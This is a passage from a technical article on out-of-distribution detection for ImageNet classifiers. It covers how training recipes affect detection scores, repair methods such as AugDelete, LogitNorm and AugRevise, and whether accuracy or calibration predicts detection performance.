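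The same study ranked the detectors on each model and averaged the ranks. SCALE had the best mean rank, 5.15 (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 6.22), and GRAM's was 6.54 (5.84 to 7.24). However, SCALE's AUROC varied widely between models, while GRAM and fDBD lost only about two points on average relative to the baseline.

These findings are compatible because a rank compares a detector with the other 20 on the same model, whereas the loss compares it with its own result on the baseline. Only ten of the 56 models use improved recipes such as V2 and timm's. A detector that ranked 1st on 45 models and 18th on the other 11 would have a better mean rank (4.3) than one that ranked 6th on all 56, but it would be a poor choice for anyone whose checkpoint is among the 11.

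A method with a small average loss can still do badly on a particular checkpoint. For example, fDBD accepted 74.8% of OOD images on the ResNet-50 that is probably V2, almost as many as MLS. For models with strong regularisation, Krumpl and colleagues recommend KNN, GRAM and the relative Mahalanobis score, which subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training images. These three scores also worked fairly well on the four ViT-B/16 models they tested, while the methods that reshape activations got much worse.

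Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also found that the best score depends on the type of unknown image. For VGG-13 networks on small images, energy and MLS were among the best scores when the unknown images were similar to the training classes. As the images became less similar, scores based on class averages, class boundaries or nearest neighbours became the best. For finetuned vision transformers, which did not follow this pattern, the leading scores often measured how much of the feature vector lies outside the directions in which the training features vary.

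A further test covered 21 scores, 47 ImageNet models and eight OOD sets, and compared OOD images only with correctly classified ID images. The Mahalanobis++ score was the best choice in 34% of the cases and the original Mahalanobis score in 6%. Mahalanobis++ was also the best single score for the ViT-B/16, Swin and ConvNeXt families. This is useful support for the results in *Mahalanobis++* because it comes from researchers who did not propose the method. Across the 16 ResNet-50 recipes, fDBD was the best single score.

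Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that even the best single score for all 47 models did much worse than the best score for each case. Its AUGRC, an error measure averaged over all thresholds, was 0.00464 higher. The gap was only 0.00125 for the best member of a random set of about eight scores, and 0.00105 when the set was chosen based on the network's degree of neural collapse. To get this benefit, a developer needs OOD images that resemble those in the application to find the best member of the set. Trying several different kinds of score is therefore more useful than looking for the one with the best published average.

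### A procedure for three kinds of checkpoint

The first step is to find out which recipe produced the checkpoint. If the deployed system returns only probabilities, GEN is the natural choice for any recipe, with MSP as a baseline. Otherwise, the scores to try depend on the recipe and architecture.

- For a convolutional network like V1, trained with ordinary labels, start with NNGuide, SCALE, ASH and ReAct. Add MLS as a simple baseline and KNN as a check that does not use the logits. Networks trained with label-preserving augmentation probably belong here too.
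- For a convolutional network like V2, trained with label smoothing or mixing, avoid energy and the scores built on it, including ReAct, ASH, SCALE and NNGuide. Start with GEN, KNN and GRAM, and add both Mahalanobis scores, preferring the normalised one if near-OOD images are the main concern. Keep MLS in the comparison for timm's A recipes, whose binary cross-entropy loss may leave the logits in better condition.
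- For a transformer or ConvNeXt, start with the Mahalanobis++ score and GEN. Add the original Mahalanobis score for an augreg model, but include synthetic images in the test, because some finetuning settings make that score accept them. Leave out ASH and SCALE unless a test on the particular checkpoint supports them.

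## Restoring separation after training and by changing the recipe

Choosing a suitable score works around the damage in a V2 checkpoint, and further training can repair part of it. The repair that takes the least compute retrains only the last layer. On ResNet-50 V2, it raises the AUROC of the MLS from 72.84% to 83.08%, level with V1, but lowers accuracy from 80.92% to 80.31%. Repairs that take more compute change the training objective for the whole network.

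### Retraining the last layer on ordinary labels

Xiong and colleagues reasoned that if smoothing and mixing harm the logits much more than the features, replacing the layer between them should undo most of the harm. Their method, AugDelete, has three steps:

1. Run the training images through the network once, without random distortions, and store each image's features with its one-hot label.
2. Starting from the checkpoint's own $W$ and $b$, train only these on the stored features with ordinary cross-entropy, without smoothing or mixing. Xiong and colleagues use 15 epochs and a learning rate that starts at 0.01.
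3. Put the new last layer back into the network.

In ResNet-50, the last layer holds about 2 million of the 25.6 million parameters. The 15 epochs train only this layer on stored features, so most of the compute goes to the single pass through the convolutional layers that extracts those features. Using a tenth of the training images gives much of the gain, and the improvement levels off at 20% to 30%, which is two to three gigabytes of stored features. The new logits have a different scale, so the detection threshold has to be set again.

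The table shows the AUROC of each score on ResNet-50, averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD images.

| Score | V2 | V2 with AugDelete | V1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN | 82.46% | 83.10% | 83.31% |
| ViM | 57.01% | 83.10% | 82.38% |
| MLS | 72.84% | 83.08% | 83.02% |
| Energy | 52.88% | 81.83% | 82.68% |
| ASH | 53.53% | 81.70% | 83.97% |
| MSP | 77.01% | 81.61% | 80.63% |
| KNN | 79.91% | 79.91% | 80.64% |
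| NNGuide | 65.77% | 77.54% | 86.68% |

AugDelete makes Energy and ASH, which performed close to chance on V2, usable again. KNN's results stay the same because AugDelete doesn't change the features. GEN already reached 82.46% on the unchanged checkpoint, so a developer who would otherwise have used GEN gains only 0.6 points from AugDelete. The method is most useful when the rest of a system depends on the MLS or energy score.

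FPR95 recovers less than AUROC. The repair lowers the MLS's FPR95 from 84.75% to 63.11%, which is still above V1's 53.02%. Most of the remaining gap is on far-OOD images, where FPR95 is 56.18% after the repair and 38.20% on V1. KNN on the unrepaired V2 checkpoint has an FPR95 of 55.09%, lower than the MLS reaches after the repair.

### Which networks benefit

Xiong and colleagues applied AugDelete to eight torchvision networks. The table gives the MLS results, and its last column gives V1's results where torchvision has weights from the simple recipe.

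| Architecture | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy | V1 AUROC and FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 72.8% → 83.1% | 84.7% → 63.1% | 80.9% → 80.3% | 83.0%, 53.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 77.3% → 79.5% | 68.6% → 63.1% | 72.2% → 70.2% | 80.3%, 55.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 75.7% → 84.5% | 83.6% → 60.0% | 81.2% → 80.9% | 83.9%, 54.2% |
| WideResNet-50 | 67.4% → 80.3% | 89.7% → 74.3% | 81.6% → 81.5% | 83.9%, 54.6% |
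| RegNet | 75.3% → 82.3% | 90.3% → 75.3% | 83.0% → 82.9% | 83.4%, 58.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 80.5% → 84.1% | 64.0% → 56.4% | 83.6% → 83.0% | |
| Swin-T | 80.2% → 86.0% | 74.3% → 53.4% | 81.6% → 81.3% | |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.9% → 85.9% | 85.7% → 50.1% | 81.1% → 81.0% | |

The two transformers end up with the highest AUROCs and the lowest FPR95s. Among the convolutional networks, only ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50 regain V1's AUROC, and none regains V1's FPR95. WideResNet-50 and RegNet still have an FPR95 of about 75%, too high for most uses. On RegNet, GEN reaches an AUROC of 84.2% without retraining, two points more than the repaired MLS. MobileNetV2 loses the most accuracy, two points, and gains two points of AUROC.

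The controlled ResNet-18 runs on ImageNet-200 help to show what the last layer can and cannot fix.

| Training recipe | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recipe | 87.01% | 86.72% |
| Label smoothing | 84.00% | 84.86% |
| Mixup or CutMix at random | 85.09% | 85.80% |
| Smoothing and mixing | 83.30% | 84.96% |
| Full V2 recipe | 81.96% | 86.35% |

Retraining the last layer didn't help with the simple recipe, so extra training isn't beneficial in itself. It recovered most of the loss under the full V2 recipe, but less than a third of the three points lost with label smoothing alone. Xiong and colleagues describe the improvement for smoothing and mixing as large, which these figures don't support, and they attribute the remaining loss to the features. Smoothing barely reduced KNN's performance, so any damage to the features is probably in the lengths of their vectors, which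 KNN doesn't use. Alternatively, 15 epochs may have been too few to undo the old weights.

Xiong and colleagues also finetuned the whole network for 15 epochs in the same way. They report little or no benefit, but for ResNet-50 the far-OOD FPR95 fell to 45.45%, almost eleven points lower than with the last layer alone, while accuracy dropped by 0.2 points. For Swin-T, finetuning the whole network was worse on every measure, and far-OOD FPR95 rose from 37.79% to 51.26%. Full finetuning may therefore be worth trying on convolutional networks.

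### Normalising the logits of a finished network

Logit normalisation needs no training at all. It divides the largest logit by the overall size of the image's logit vector:

$$S_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\max_k\,(v_k-\bar v)}{\lVert v-\bar v\rVert_p}, \qquad \lVert u\rVert_p = \Big(\sum_k |u_k|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Here $\bar v$ is the average logit. Cattelan and Silva (2023) proposed the method in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* for rejecting wrong predictions. They choose its only setting, $p$, by trying several values on labelled validation images and keeping the one that ranks errors best. If no value beats plain MSP, they use MSP instead. Fewer than 500 images are enough to choose $p$ for ImageNet.

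According to Xia and colleagues, this offsets label smoothing because wrong predictions in a smoothed network have larger top logits than correct ones with the same MSP, and normalisation lowers the scores of the wrong predictions.

In an example with 1,000 classes and $p = 5$, image A has logits of 10 and 8 for its two leading classes, and image B has 14 and 12. All other logits are zero, so each image's average logit is close to zero and subtracting it changes almost nothing.

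| Image | Two largest logits | MSP | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 8 | 0.85 | 0.945 |
| B | 14, 12 | 0.88 | 0.927 |

For both images, the largest logit leads the second largest by 2. MSP ranks B higher because B's top two classes outweigh the other 998 more strongly. The normalised score ranks A higher because it depends on the lead relative to the size of the logits, and this ratio is larger for A.

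The proof by Xia and colleagues covers a slightly different case, in which every logit rises by the same amount. Subtracting the average would cancel that rise, so they also consider the case in the example, where only the leading logits rise. They confirmed on a smoothed ResNet-50 that, among images with similar MSPs, the normalised score usually falls as the largest logit grows.

An ordinary network has no such imbalance to correct, and Xia and colleagues found that normalisation made almost no difference there.

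Cattelan and Silva tested normalisation on 84 ImageNet classifiers, and 58 improved noticeably. They measured error ranking on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is random. EfficientNet-V2-XL, an accurate network with unusually poor confidence scores, improved from 0.44 with MSP to 0.17. Normalisation let it reach a 2% error rate while still answering on 55% of images, a rate it could not reach with MSP however many images it rejected. VGG16, an older and less accurate network, got slightly worse, from 0.18 to 0.20, so MSP is the better choice for it. After this tuning, ranking the networks by selective classification performance gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

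The gains also held on corrupted images. A ResNet-50 with 80.8% accuracy, probably V2, dropped to 49.8% on images with a medium level of corruption such as blur or noise. Restoring the original accuracy meant rejecting the least confident predictions, which left 37.4% of the corrupted images with MSP and 43.7% with normalised logits.

#### Does it help with unknown classes?

These experiments do not establish that the methods improve OOD detection. Cattelan and Silva tested on corrupted photographs and newly collected images, but both sets still show classes the models were trained on. Xia and colleagues did not test OOD detection either.

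The explanation for errors doesn't settle whether logit normalisation would help detect OOD images either. Smoothing lowers the largest logits of OOD images by a smaller percentage than those of ID images, so penalising large logits might help. But the MLS and energy scores work because ID images tend to have larger logits, and normalisation removes much of that information. For pairs like the CIFAR-10 image and the house number from Liu and colleagues, which only the energy score separated, penalising large logits could give the unknown image the higher score. Until someone tests this, logit normalisation is a tool for rejecting errors, and a system that also has to reject unknown classes needs a separate OOD score.

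### RegMixup: keeping the clean images

Changing the objective can prevent some of the damage during training. Plain mixing replaces every clean image with a blend. RegMixup trains on both, by adding the two losses:

$$L_{\text{RegMixup}} = L_{\text{CE}}(v, y) + L_{\text{CE}}(v^{\text{mix}}, y^{\text{mix}})$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $v$ and $y$ are the logits and one-hot label of a clean image, and $v^{\text{mix}}$ and $y^{\text{mix}}$ are the logits and label of a blended image. A clean terrier photograph keeps a target of 1 for the terrier class. Processing both the clean and the blended image roughly doubles the computation per epoch.

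Mixing strength has an unexpected effect. The table shows average AUROCs on ImageNet-200 with the MLS. For comparison, the simple recipe scores 87.0%. The results in the last column also use the separation loss from AugRevise, described below.

| α | Plain Mixup | RegMixup | With the separation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 86.5% | 81.5% | 87.3% |
| 1 | 84.7% | 82.1% | 87.5% |
| 10 | 81.8% | 87.0% | 87.7% |

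Unlike plain Mixup, RegMixup gets better with stronger mixing. At $\alpha = 10$, nearly every blend is close to half and half, so the network can easily learn to treat blends and clean images differently. Many blends are almost clean at $\alpha = 0.2$, and their softened labels conflict with the one-hot labels of the clean images.

That can't fully explain the result at $\alpha = 0.2$, where RegMixup scores five points below plain Mixup even though it adds an ordinary loss on clean images. Xiong and colleagues give no reason, and the two columns may differ in another setting, such as whether they also used CutMix. Of the three settings, only the strong one has evidence in its favour. It matched the simple recipe's AUROC and raised accuracy from 86.37% to 87.58%.

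### LogitNorm: normalising during training

LogitNorm divides the logits by their length inside the training loss. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) introduced it and tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with the softmax probability as the detection score. For an image of class $y$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{LogitNorm}} = -\log\frac{e^{v_y/(\tau\lVert v\rVert)}}{\sum_i e^{v_i/(\tau\lVert v\rVert)}}$$

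where $\lVert v\rVert$ is the ordinary length of the logit vector and $\tau$ is a fixed temperature. Doubling all the logits also doubles the length, so a network can't lower this loss just by enlarging its logits. Only the direction of the logit vector matters. With 1,000 classes, the correct class can lead all the others by at most about $1/\tau$ in the scaled logits, so a temperature of 0.05 would cap the lead at about 20.

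LogitNorm has a similar formula to methods that normalise a finished network, but it changes how the network learns. After training, its users compute an ordinary score such as MSP.

Anyone who also needs calibrated probabilities from a LogitNorm network has to apply the same scaling to its logits after training as during it. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a ResNet-18 trained with LogitNorm on CIFAR-10 had an ECE of 58.7% with raw logits and 4.1% with normalised ones.

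Ding and colleagues also found a weakness in the features that LogitNorm produces. The length of the logit vector is roughly proportional to the length of the feature vector, so LogitNorm in effect divides the logits by an image's distance from the origin of the feature space. They report that this concentrates the features in a few directions and draws them towards the origin, where OOD images also tend to lie. On CIFAR images, LogitNorm worked well with MSP but badly with ReAct, which needs informative individual features.

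ELogitNorm, a replacement for LogitNorm, divides the logits by the average distance to the decision boundaries, which fDBD also uses. It has no temperature to tune. The features spread over more directions than with LogitNorm, and on a CIFAR-10 network trained this way, ReAct and SCALE worked about as well as MSP. A 200-epoch run on ImageNet-200 reached 87.12% accuracy, compared with 86.41% for LogitNorm and 86.58% for cross-entropy.

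### AugRevise: separating clean images from blends

AugRevise, the second method by Xiong and colleagues, drops label smoothing from the V2 recipe, replaces ordinary mixing with RegMixup plus a separation loss, and finally retrains the last layer with AugDelete. It keeps TrivialAugment and Random Erasing because they do little harm to the logits.

The separation loss compares a clean image with a blend. Let $m$ be the larger of the two mixing shares, $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. The loss uses two quantities between 0 and 1:

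$$P_v = \frac{\sum_i e^{v_i^{\text{mix}}}}{\sum_i e^{v_i}+\sum_i e^{v_i^{\text{mix}}}}, \qquad P_\lambda = \frac{m}{m+1}$$

$P_v$ falls as the clean image's logits rise above the blend's, and $P_\lambda$ is its target. The loss is the cross-entropy between them:

$$L_{\text{sep}} = -(1-P_\lambda)\log(1-P_v) - P_\lambda\log P_v$$

It is lowest when $P_v = P_\lambda$. Solving for the energy scores gives

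$$S_{\text{energy}}(\text{clean}) - S_{\text{energy}}(\text{blend}) = \log\frac{1}{m}$$

The target gap is $\log 2$, or 0.69, for an even blend of a terrier and a bus, and 0.11 for a blend that is 90% terrier.

Xiong and colleagues describe the target as a ratio of $1/m$ between the largest logits, which would make a clean image's largest logit twice that of an even blend, but their formula applies the ratio to the sums of exponentials. If the clean image has an energy score of 10, the best value for an even blend is therefore 9.31, not 5. The loss also rises when the gap exceeds its target, so it encourages a small but consistent separation. Developers should follow the formula, since it appears to be what the experiments tested.

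The results in the RegMixup table suggest that the term is useful. AUROC stayed between 87.3% and 87.7% at all three mixing strengths with the term, but ranged from 81.5% to 87.0% with RegMixup alone. Adding label smoothing back into the complete AugRevise recipe lowered AUROC from 87.88% to 87.17% and slightly reduced accuracy.

### The objectives compared on ImageNet-1K

The next table compares ResNet-50s on OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K test, all scored with MSP except in the second row. ELogitNorm's results come from Ding and colleagues, and the rest come from Xiong and colleagues. The table includes AugMix, the label-preserving augmentation, as a simpler alternative.

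| Training | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Average FPR95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 76.02% | 85.23% | 58.57% | 76.18% |
| V1, scored with MLS | 76.46% | 89.58% | 53.02% | 76.18% |
| RegMixup | 77.04% | 86.31% | 57.12% | 76.68% |
| AugMix | 77.49% | 86.67% | 55.70% | 77.63% |
| LogitNorm | 74.62% | 91.54% | 49.94% | 76.45% |
| ELogitNorm | 76.88% | 93.19% | 46.14% | |
| AugRevise | 79.25% | 90.31% | 49.06% | 77.70% |

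With the same score, LogitNorm's far-OOD AUROC is six points higher than V1's, but its near-OOD AUROC is more than one point lower. The near-OOD loss comes from SSB-hard, where AUROC fell from 72.09% to 67.50%. On NINCO, the other near-OOD set, it rose from 79.95% to 81.73%. Scoring V1 with the MLS achieves much of the far-OOD gain without retraining. The average AUROC is 83.08% for LogitNorm and 83.02% for V1 with the MLS.

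RegMixup brings only small gains, and AugMix does slightly better on every measure without blending labels. ELogitNorm has the best far-OOD result and AugRevise the best near-OOD result. AugRevise has the advantage of two image augmentations and a retrained last layer, so the table does not show how much its separation loss contributes on ImageNet-1K.

With AugRevise, the logit scores also perform almost equally well. MSP, MLS, energy and GEN all have average AUROCs between 84.77% and 84.87%, whereas on V2 they differ by up to 30 points. KNN reaches 82.56%, two points above V1, so the features improve as well.

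### What each budget buys

Training with AugRevise from scratch takes more compute than finetuning with it. Xiong and colleagues also finetuned the V2 checkpoint with the AugRevise loss for ten epochs. The table compares the options for ResNet-50, with AUROC and FPR95 averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD images.

| Starting point and method | New training | Score | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
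| V2, unchanged | none | KNN | 79.9% | 55.1% | 80.9% |
| V1, unchanged | none | NNGuide | 86.7% | 44.8% | 76.2% |
| V2 with AugDelete | 15 epochs, last layer | MLS | 83.1% | 63.1% | 80.3% |
| V2 with AugRevise | 10 epochs | MLS | 84.6% | 54.0% | 79.9% |
| AugRevise from scratch | 100 epochs | MLS | 84.8% | 49.1% | 77.7% |
| AugRevise from scratch | 100 epochs | NNGuide | 87.2% | 43.6% | 77.7% |

Some options require no training. If 76% accuracy is enough, the simplest is to load V1 and use NNGuide, which separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution images better than any repaired version of V2 in the table. If the application needs V2's accuracy, GEN, KNN and GRAM remain the first scores to try. Logit normalisation is worth adding when the system also has to reject its own errors.

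AugDelete, which retrains only the last layer, is best suited to transformers and to systems that must keep using the MLS or energy score. For a convolutional network, MLS after AugDelete may perform little or no better than GEN and KNN on the original checkpoint, so it should be compared with them first. A fifth of the training images is enough for a first attempt.

Finetuning V2 with AugRevise for ten epochs gives almost the same AUROC as the full run and keeps two more points of accuracy. FPR95 is five points worse, mostly because of far-OOD images, where it is 41.85% instead of the full run's 35.74%. This is the best compromise in the table for someone who needs close to 80% accuracy and can train the whole network briefly. ELogitNorm is a newer option for far-OOD images. Ding and colleagues used it to finetune a ResNet-50 for 30 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001, but their baseline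 results match V1's, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on V2.

A full training run with AugRevise, scored with NNGuide, gives the best separation in the table, but its AUROC is only half a point higher than V1's with the same score. The accuracy gain is clearer, at 1.5 points with no loss of separation, though part of it probably reflects the extra computation for blends. A developer with a larger budget could train for longer. On ImageNet-200, a 200-epoch run that combined AugRevise with the rest of the V2 recipe reached 88.14% accuracy and an average AUROC of 88.3%, compared with 88.08% and 82.0% for V2 itself. High accuracy and good separation are therefore compatible on the smaller dataset. Xiong and colleagues trained AugRevise for only 100 epochs on ImageNet-1K, so it is not yet known whether a 600-epoch run would match V2's 80.9% accuracy there and keep the separation.

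## Testing the result, and whether accuracy or calibration can stand in for the test

Among networks that differ only in their training recipe, neither accuracy nor calibration predicts OOD detection well enough to replace a direct test, even though several large studies found that more accurate classifiers also detect OOD images better. A substitute would save work, because the test requires collecting unknown images, running several detectors and tuning each one. Accuracy is already reported for almost every checkpoint, and ECE can be computed from labelled ID images alone.

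### The case that a better classifier is a better detector

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, made the most direct case that accuracy can stand in for the test. They trained a small convolutional network on some of the classes in each of several small datasets and used the remaining classes as unknowns. Across datasets and three training methods, accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.95. Much of this correlation probably comes from differences between the datasets. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and easy to tell from unseen digits, while both tasks are hard on TinyImageNet, a set of small ImageNet pictures. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that the more accurate of two networks trained on the same data will also be better at detecting unknowns.

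The paper's ImageNet test is more relevant. It used pretrained networks from five families, including ResNet, EfficientNet and ViT, and two sets of 1,000 unknown classes from ImageNet-21K. The correlation between accuracy on the training classes and detection of unknown classes was 0.88 for unknown classes close in meaning to the training classes and 0.63 for distant ones. Among ResNets alone, it was 0.99 and 1.00.

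They also improved a single network step by step. The table shows the results on TinyImageNet with 20 known and 180 unknown classes, scored with the MLS.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs | 64.3% | 69.6% |
| 200 epochs, cosine schedule | 77.7% | 74.8% |
| RandAugment added | 79.8% | 76.6% |
| 600 epochs, with warm-up | 82.5% | 78.4% |
| Label smoothing added | 84.2% | 83.0% |
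| Five networks combined | 85.3% | 84.0% |

Label smoothing raised AUROC by 4.6 points on TinyImageNet but lowered the AUROC of the maximum logit score (MLS) by three points on ImageNet-200. Vaze and colleagues chose the smoothing strength by validation accuracy, which led them to use 0.9 on TinyImageNet, far above the usual 0.1, and no smoothing on their other small benchmarks. Such strong regularisation may help a small network trained on only 20 classes, but no experiment explains why the effect changes direction. The ImageNet-200 results are more relevant to an ImageNet classifier.

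Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, compared 525 public classifiers, mainly with MSP. They built a separate test for each model:

1. Take the ImageNet-21K classes that remain after removing those that overlap with the 1,000 training classes.
2. Measure the model's average confidence on 150 images of each class.
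3. Sort the classes by this confidence and form 11 groups of 1,000 classes, from the easiest for this model to the hardest.
4. Compute the AUROC for each group on 50 other images per class.

The rank correlation between accuracy and average AUROC was 0.65. Among the most accurate fifth of the models, it dropped to between 0.34 and 0.43, depending on the difficulty level. In that fifth, the ability to rank correct predictions above wrong ones correlated more strongly with average AUROC, at 0.54 to 0.77. A developer can measure this ability without OOD images, so it may help to shortlist checkpoints for MSP. It is less useful for scores like GRAM that cannot be used to find errors.

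Zhang and colleagues compared a plain ResNet-50 with six others trained with different augmentations, and concluded that augmentation often helps detection. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC, calculated from their seven networks, is 0.75 for MSP on near-OOD images, but only 0.32 for MSP and 0.04 for ASH on far-OOD images. Seven networks is a small sample, but the contrast suggests that the link between accuracy and detection depends on the detection score.

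### Why MSP follows accuracy

Part of the link between accuracy and MSP is arithmetic. A random ID image is correctly classified with probability $a$, the accuracy, so

$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-a) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$$

The two terms on the right compare correctly classified and wrongly classified ID images, respectively, with OOD images. In the study by Krumpl and colleagues, they average 90.72% and 67.70% for MSP. If both stayed the same while accuracy rose from 76.2% (V1) to 80.9% (V2), MSP's AUROC would rise by 1.1 points. GRAM's would barely change, because its two values are almost equal. MSP's AUROC fell by 3.6 points between V1 and V2, so the newer recipe lowered it by more than the extra accuracy could raise it.

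Vaze and colleagues offer a further explanation for the MLS. Cross-entropy training lengthens the feature vectors of images that the network classifies easily, while those of difficult images stay shorter. A stronger classifier produces even longer vectors for familiar images, and unknown images tend to behave like difficult ones. Vaze and colleagues assume one-hot targets, and label smoothing limits the growth in vector length that their explanation relies on.

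*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) gives direct evidence that the choice of score matters. With MSP, the share of OOD images that the ImageNet models accepted fell roughly as accuracy rose. When each model used its best detector instead, this relationship disappeared, and the models trained only on ImageNet-1K all performed about equally well.

### Fifty-six networks with one architecture

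To isolate the effect of the training recipe, Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 ResNet-50s, none of them tuned for OOD detection. The table gives each group's range of accuracy and its range of AUROC averaged over 21 detectors and eight OOD sets.

| Group | Networks | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original baseline | 1 | 76.19% | 89.07% |
| Adversarial training | 15 | 54.55–75.90% | 70.62–88.90% |
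| Augmentation, including MixUp and CutMix | 22 | 60.22–78.62% | 79.65–89.72% |
| Self-supervised or contrastive training | 7 | 68.99–77.37% | 79.02–87.99% |
| Improved recipes (V2 and timm) | 10 | 77.45–80.92% | 74.33–86.74% |
| Random filters that never train | 1 | 74.87% | 79.83% |

They report that AUROC rises with accuracy up to the baseline (rank correlation 0.38) and then declines slightly (−0.082). Across all networks, the correlation is 0.04. FPR95 follows the same pattern in reverse.

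The rising part of the trend depends heavily on adversarially trained networks, which are trained on images altered to mislead them. This training makes a network harder to fool but usually less accurate. These networks make up half of the 30 up to and including the baseline, and four of the five with an accuracy below 65%. The trend is therefore of little use for choosing between two ordinary checkpoints.

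The decline looks very weak at −0.082, but the method of calculation probably explains much of that. Krumpl and colleagues appear to have pooled the separate results for every detector and kind of OOD image. In such a pool, the differences between detectors and OOD sets hide the differences between networks. Their supplement also lists one average AUROC per network, and these averages give much stronger correlations:

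| Networks | Number | Rank correlation of accuracy with average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the baseline | 30 | 0.76 |
| The same, without adversarial training | 15 | 0.42 |
| From the baseline upwards | 27 | −0.58 |

The decline, however, comes mainly from the difference between groups, since all ten improved recipes have a lower average AUROC than the baseline. Krumpl and colleagues found no significant correlation between accuracy and AUROC within the augmentation group or within the improved recipes, so the decline is not evidence that accuracy itself harms detection. A ResNet-50 with 80% accuracy is still a warning sign, because people usually reach that figure with an improved recipe.

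The averages also include detectors developed on models trained with the old recipe. As accuracy rises past the baseline, the performance of SCALE and ReAct drops steeply, while that of GEN and GRAM hardly drops. A developer who uses GEN can therefore expect a smaller loss than average.

### What each study held fixed

The studies disagree less than their correlations suggest, because they varied different things.

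| Study | What differed between the networks | Correlation of accuracy with AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Vaze and colleagues, small datasets | Dataset and training method | 0.95 |
| Vaze and colleagues, ImageNet | Architecture and pretraining | 0.88 (hard), 0.63 (easy) |
| Vaze and colleagues, ResNets only | Member of the ResNet family | 0.99 (hard), 1.00 (easy) |
| Galil and colleagues | Architecture, size, pretraining and recipe | 0.65 |
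| Krumpl and colleagues | Recipe only | 0.38 up to the baseline, −0.082 above it |

The first three rows use ordinary correlations and the last two use rank correlations, so only large differences between them matter.

A larger network trained in the same way usually learns better features, which can help both classification and detection. A new recipe can instead raise accuracy by changing the targets, which also changes the logits. Galil and colleagues took their models from torchvision 0.10 and timm 0.4.12, both released in mid-2021. V2 and timm's A recipes appeared later, so the study contains little evidence about them.

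Xiong and colleagues' MLS results for five convolutional architectures fit this explanation. With V1 weights, the architectures rank almost the same by accuracy as by near-OOD AUROC. With V2 weights, MobileNetV2 has the lowest accuracy and the highest near-OOD AUROC, while WideResNet-50 has the second-highest accuracy and the lowest AUROC. Accuracy is therefore a reasonable first guide to near-OOD detection among networks that share a simple recipe, but not between recipes.

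Pretraining also complicates the test. The unknown classes in both earlier ImageNet studies come from ImageNet-21K, and some of the tested models had trained on that collection. Vaze and colleagues note that their ViT had already seen categories from the unknown sets. Such a model may detect these classes well but do worse on classes that are new to it.

### Calibration is no substitute

Vaze and colleagues also make the argument for calibration. With unlimited data, a network that minimises cross-entropy gives perfectly calibrated probabilities. A network with lower test error should be closer to this ideal, so its low confidence should be a better sign of an unknown class.

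This argument has two gaps. Calibration is measured only on images from the training distribution, so two networks with identical outputs on ID images have the same ECE even if one gives full confidence to every OOD image. Label smoothing also makes even the ideal network's probabilities closer to uniform than the true ones.

The ResNet-50 checkpoints show how little a low ECE guarantees:

| Checkpoint | ECE | Average AUROC |
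|---|---|---|
| timm D | 2.97% | 83.47% |
| Baseline | 3.62% | 89.07% |
| timm A3 | 6.60% | 79.07% |
| timm C.1 | 22.05% | 83.05% |
| V2 | 41.27% | 74.33% |

The D checkpoint is slightly better calibrated than the baseline, but its average AUROC is 5.6 points lower. D and C.1 detect OOD images almost equally well, although C.1's ECE is seven times as high. Krumpl and colleagues found a correlation of −0.17 between ECE and AUROC in their pooled results, mostly because of the adversarially trained networks. An ECE as high as V2's is a reason to suspect poor OOD detection, but a model with a low ECE still needs the OOD test.

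Improving a finished network's calibration also does not repair its MLS ranking. Temperature scaling could lower V2's ECE, but it divides every logit by the same positive number, so the order of images by largest logit stays the same, and so does the MLS AUROC. Changing that order requires an operation that affects images differently, such as retraining the last layer.

Temperature scaling can, by contrast, improve an MSP ranking. On V1, Zhang and colleagues found that it raised MSP's AUROC from 76.02% to 77.14% on near-OOD images and from 85.23% to 87.56% on far-OOD images. The far-OOD result was still below the 89.57% that the MLS reached without scaling.

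### Faults in the test sets

The quality of an OOD test depends on its images. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of several popular OOD sets and counted those that contained an object from the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| OOD set | Images showing an ImageNet class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy, from Vaze and colleagues | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard, from Vaze and colleagues | 41.6% |
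| The set from Galil and colleagues | 38.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these errors affect whole categories. For example, Places includes hayfields, although hay is an ImageNet class. Others affect only individual photographs, such as one of a zebra in the "striped" category of Textures.

These errors limit the score a detector can get by behaving correctly. Suppose a detector ranks every truly unknown image in SSB-hard below every ID image and treats the mislabelled 41.6% like ordinary ID images. Its AUROC would be 0.584 × 100% + 0.416 × 50%, or 79.2%, and its FPR95 would be 39.5%. It could score higher only by rejecting pictures of known objects. OpenOOD's version of SSB-hard covers 980 of the original 1,000 classes, so it probably has much the same problem.

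The errors also penalise better classifiers. In one picture of a flying fox, a ViT confidently recognised the oranges in the background, while a weaker ResNet-50 mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence. The test counted the ViT's answer as a failure and the ResNet-50's as a success.

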